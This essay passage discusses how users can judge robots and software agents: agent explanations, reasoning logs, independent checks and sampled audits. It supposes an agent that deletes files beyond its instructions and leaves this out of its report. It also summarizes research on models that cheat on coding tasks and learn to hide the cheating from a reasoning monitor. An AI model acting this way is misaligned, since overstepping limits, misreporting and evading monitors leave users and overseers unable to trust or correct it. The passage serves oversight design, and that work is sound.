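People following a robot can see it turn, but users may not see a software agent exceed its instructions. If an agent asked to back up a folder deletes old files to make room, the user may learn about the deletion only from the agent's own report, or never. The agent's explanation then determines both what the user knows about the deviation and what they think of it. An experiment on such agents should therefore record whether users notice an overstep that the agent leaves out of its report, as well as how they rate the ones it justifies.

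### Logs and independent checks

Israelsen groups explanation with verification and certification as forms of assurance because all three are meant to help a user trust a machine appropriately. Unlike the other two, an explanation comes from the machine whose judgement is in question.

A log can help if the software records sensor readings and rejected routes at the moment of the decision. An investigator could then see whether the planner had considered the bridge. A log of a language model's reasoning is weaker evidence because the model writes it, but it is still worth keeping. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that a second model caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. When they trained the first model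 to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, it learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. A developer who penalises a model for misconduct revealed in its log may therefore remove the evidence without changing the behaviour.

Logs mostly help after the event. An operator whose robot is at the edge of a riverbed needs a check that works in seconds, such as a drone's view of the ground or a second sensor that fails in different conditions. The microphone provided such a check on the reconnaissance robot's broken camera. A second camera of the same type might have missed the same gunman and made the mistake seem confirmed.

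Leaving the checking to the user is risky. In an experiment by Ullrich and colleagues, 110 people imagined going on a four-week safari and leaving their cat with a feeding robot. Each day they chose between an enjoyable excursion and a dull drive to a village from which they could check on the cat. The robot worked well for most of the month, and people checked less and less. In the fourth week it failed for three days in a row, and the cat died if its owner went on excursions on all three. A demonstration of the robot's skills and reports from other users had little lasting effect compared with people's own experience. The scenario was imaginary, and skipping a check on a machine with a good record is often sensible. But people will probably scrutinize a robot's justifications least after those justifications have held up for several weeks.

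Someone other than the operator could instead check a random sample of deviations against the logs, but this would be slow for a single robot. If one stated reason in ten is false and an auditor examines one deviation in ten, each deviation has a 1% chance of exposing a false reason. The auditor would have only about a 40% chance of finding at least one false reason after 50 deviations, and would need about 300 deviations for a 95% chance. A manufacturer that pooled the logs of 100 robots would reach that total after three deviations per robot, provided the robots run the same software and the auditor can recognise a false reason.

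Robinette drew a different lesson from the people who followed his robot through the smoke, telling R&D World that robots "need to be able to tell people when they should not be trusted." A robot that detects that its camera has failed should say so. But the reconnaissance robot called the building safe even though its camera was broken, so the warning has to come from something other than the failed part.
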